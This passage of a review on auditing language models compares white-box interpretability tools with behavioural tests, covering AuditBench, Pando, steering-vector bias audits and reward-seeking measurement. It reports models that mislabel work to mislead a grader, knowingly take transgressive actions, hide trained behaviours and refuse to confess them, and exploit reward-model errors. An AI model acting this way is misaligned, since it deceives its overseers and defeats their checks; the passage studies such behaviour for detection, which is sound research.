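Similar signs have appeared in later models. In one training transcript examined in an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model broke an instruction and labelled its work as if it had followed it. Its written output never mentioned a grader, but the autoencoder's descriptions of the transcript included reasoning about how to mislead one. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says that the model shows significant rates of test awareness and reasoning about grading, as Opus 4.8 did,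 and does not always put either into words. Anthropic's interpretability analyses also indicate that when Mythos 5 takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, it is aware that they are transgressive.

### Searching for hidden behaviours

These findings suggest that white-box tools can find things that a model's written output omits. They don't show whether an auditor with limited time would do better with these tools than with more behavioural tests. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B.

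The researchers trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring some interests over others. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest. An automated investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it questioned the model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

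With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box. One had the model continue raw text, another had it write the user's next message, and the third set the opening words of its answer. Combined with a second language model that generated many varied prompts, these tools raised success to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the second model, none of them did better than ordinary chat.

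The white-box tools did worse, and their value depended on the target's training. For models taught with documents and given the weaker training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. For models taught with conversations and given the same weaker training, it stayed at about 34%. Against the stronger training, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for the document group and 3.8 for the conversation group. A tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty did particularly badly, with a success rate of 22.3% across all 56 models. It often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

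In one case, sparse autoencoder features pointed the investigator to the subject on which a model was biased, and the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. But with either of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 runs on the same model. In another case, a model treated one group of users more favourably than others, and no white-box tool helped. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, the model wrote messages from that group, which revealed the bias.

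The black-box tools did better partly because the second language model could tailor its prompts to a hint from the investigator, while the sparse autoencoder and two other white-box tools ran on a fixed set of 50 general prompts. Those prompts might never have triggered a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. The best black-box tools also require control over the exact text the model receives, which an ordinary chat window does not provide.

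Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to make good use of helpful tools and evidence. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did so. In other runs, sparse autoencoder features correctly pointed towards programming tests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the specific fault. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools.

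No tool did well on the hardest group, the models taught with conversations and given the stronger training. The average success rate on this group was 22.2%, and the best tool beat ordinary chat by 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of the four groups is most like a model that developed a hidden behaviour by accident.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a more favourable result for white-box tools with a single target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed errors in the models that score its answers. Investigators using a natural-language autoencoder could identify this motive without seeing any training data, which had not been reliably possible with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders did not help. But the natural-language autoencoder started as a copy of the target, so it already had some of the target's knowledge of the errors. When the researchers trained one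 on a later layer, its descriptions no longer mentioned the motive. The autoencoder also added nothing when investigators could search only the early training data, which contained documents about the errors.

The method also requires a lot of computation, because the autoencoder writes about 500 tokens, or pieces of words, for each activation. Describing every position in a transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, and real audits often involve longer transcripts.

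### When a model's own explanation is missing or wrong

An investigator who finds a hidden behaviour with a white-box tool might have found it just as easily by asking the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools add anything to questioning. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes-or-no questions using ten facts. One question was whether to buy a car, given facts such as its colour and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the facts. The researchers trained a third of the models to explain their real rule and a third to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant facts. The rest received no training in explanation.

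A language model then received ten decisions made by a model under study, sometimes with the output of one tool, and proposed a rule for how that model made its decisions. A second language model used that rule to predict 90 further decisions. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions.

| Information added to the ten decisions | No trained explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
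|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model for its explanation worked better than any other method when the explanation was faithful, but did slightly more harm than good when it was misleading. Gradients and relevance patching, which both score how much each fact affected the decision, helped in all three groups. The other white-box tools made little difference, and circuit tracing, which maps connections between features, scored 2.3 points lower than using no tool when explanations were faithful.

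Zhong and colleagues also tested what the tools were measuring. Scores from the two gradient-based methods distinguished facts in the rule from facts outside it with an AUC above 0.79, while scores from sparse autoencoders were at chance, about 0.50. Scores from several of the other tools depended mostly on which fact was being scored, regardless of whether the model used it. This resembles the earlier finding that a probe could read gender equally well from a network that relied on it heavily and from one that did not.

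The researchers proved a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new case $X$, $W$ the tool's output, $D$ the decisions already seen and $V$ the model's own explanation. If $A$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve, then

$$0 \leq A_{\text{with } W} - A_{\text{without } W} \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

The term $I$ is the information, in nats, that $W$ provides about $Y$ beyond everything else. A yes-or-no answer contains at most 0.69 nats. A tool that added 0.005 nats could improve accuracy by at most 5 points, and one that only repeated what the decisions and explanation already showed could not improve it at all.

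The gains look less impressive beside the researchers' results for a simple program that assumed the rule was a decision tree and never looked inside the model. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups. In the misleading group, it scored almost the same as relevance patching, so knowing what kind of rule to look for helped nearly as much there as seeing the model's internals.

The auditor in this experiment was also limited to ten random cases. A real auditor could take one case and change its facts one at a time, and eleven such queries would often show which facts mattered. White-box tools should therefore be most useful when queries are scarce, and the results support this. When the auditor had only three decisions, relevance patching improved accuracy by about 10 points for models without a faithful explanation, and the improvement shrank as the number of decisions grew.

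### A bias that a simple test missed

Black-box auditors often test for bias by changing a person's stated gender or race and comparing the outputs. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, made the change inside the model instead. They found a direction $v$ in the activations that separates, say, feminine from masculine language. They then left gender out of the prompt and changed the activation $h$ to

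$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat v + \lambda v.$$

The middle term removes any sign of gender already present along the direction. Here $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1, and $\rho$ is the amount to remove. The last term adds a chosen amount, set by $\lambda$, which runs from −1 at one end of the scale to 1 at the other. The bias score is the slope of the model's output as $\lambda$ increases.

In one task, four language models judged whether 1,000 loan applicants were good or bad credit risks. With Llama-3.1-8B, changing the stated gender moved the predicted chance of bad credit by less than one percentage point, but steering gave a score of about five. To find out whether this reflected a real risk, the researchers ran a black-box test that replaced the stated gender with first names. The table shows how many points lower the predicted chance of bad credit was for women than for men. The last column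 uses only names used almost entirely by one gender.

| Model | Stated gender | Steering | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 5.11 | 4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | 1.16 | 2.36 | 2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.30 | 1.17 | 0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −1.10 | 3.66 | 1.84 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, testing with names revealed most of the bias that steering had indicated. In Fin-Llama3-8B, it confirmed the direction of the bias, which the test with stated gender had shown incorrectly. Steering added little for Qwen2.5-7B. The audit is a good example of a white-box method leading to a better behavioural test, and the steering result is believable because of that test.

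Names are an imperfect check. When Cyberey and colleagues included names whose bearers are at least 90% male or female, the figure for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 4.26 to 1.26. Names used for only one gender may also suggest other things, such as age or ethnicity. Adding names changed how much the models relied on other facts about the applicants, such as credit history, whereas steering barely changed this.

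Steering scores can also depend heavily on the chosen direction. In a simulated criminal trial, the legal language model Saul-7B had a racial bias score of 19.66 with one direction and 4.62 with another that the researchers derived from different texts. Both scores indicated that the model convicted more often as the researchers steered it towards the representation of Black speakers. But when the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model convicted Black defendants less often, by 14.70 points. Cyberey and colleagues see such conflicts as a weakness of black-box tests, but this one could equally mean that steering does not imitate the effect of a prompt that states the defendant's race. They did not run the test with names on this task.

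### Making the grader and the user want different things

A well-designed behavioural test can sometimes answer a question that seems to require looking inside the model, such as whether it is trying to please its grader or help its users. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader usually rewards what users want, so a model with either aim will behave much the same way.

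In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught models that graders and users want different things, then observed whose wishes the models followed.

The bracket researchers needed strings on which two rules disagreed. Here, testers create the disagreement by giving the model a new belief. They also have to allow for the model preferring one option regardless of who wants it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model chooses short answers 70% of the time after learning that its grader prefers them and its users prefer long ones, and 40% of the time after learning the reverse. A fixed preference for short answers would affect both figures equally, so the 30-point difference reflects whose preferences the model follows.

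This kind of test can measure how much an aim affects a model's choices, which a description of a few activations cannot do. But it compares only the aims the researchers thought of, and it requires a way to change what the model treats as true, which an outside auditor may not have. A model might also behave differently if it detected the experiment.

### Standards for claims about a model's internals

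Lee and colleagues think interpretability can serve as evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a specific test could prove it wrong. For example, "This feature causes refusals" is falsifiable if the researcher says in advance what should happen when the feature is switched off. A claim is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and after small changes to the input, and if the interpretation still holds on data unlike the training data. A claim is predictive if researchers can use it to predict what the model will do in cases that nobody has tried.

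They rated four families of methods against these standards.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have named, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and bases its answer only on those. An expert can correct a wrongly predicted concept and see how the answer changes. In one study of knee X-rays, such corrections greatly improved the predictions. However, experts have to label the concepts, and their labels seldom carry over to another task.

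Lee and colleagues are more doubtful about repairing a model by changing its sparse autoencoder features. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and the change may work on one input but not on a similar one. Several different features can also seem to control the same behaviour, and there is no principled way to tell which is the real cause. They do cite one success, where strengthening features for regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, made a model better at programming problems that needed them.

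The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and some are debatable. Probes get a "yes" for reproducibility, but one in the Llama study fell below chance on reworded inputs. Attention weights get a "no" for prediction, but attention patterns helped predict which bracket models would follow the nesting rule. Whether a claim meets the standards may depend more on how carefully researchers tested it than on the family of methods they used.
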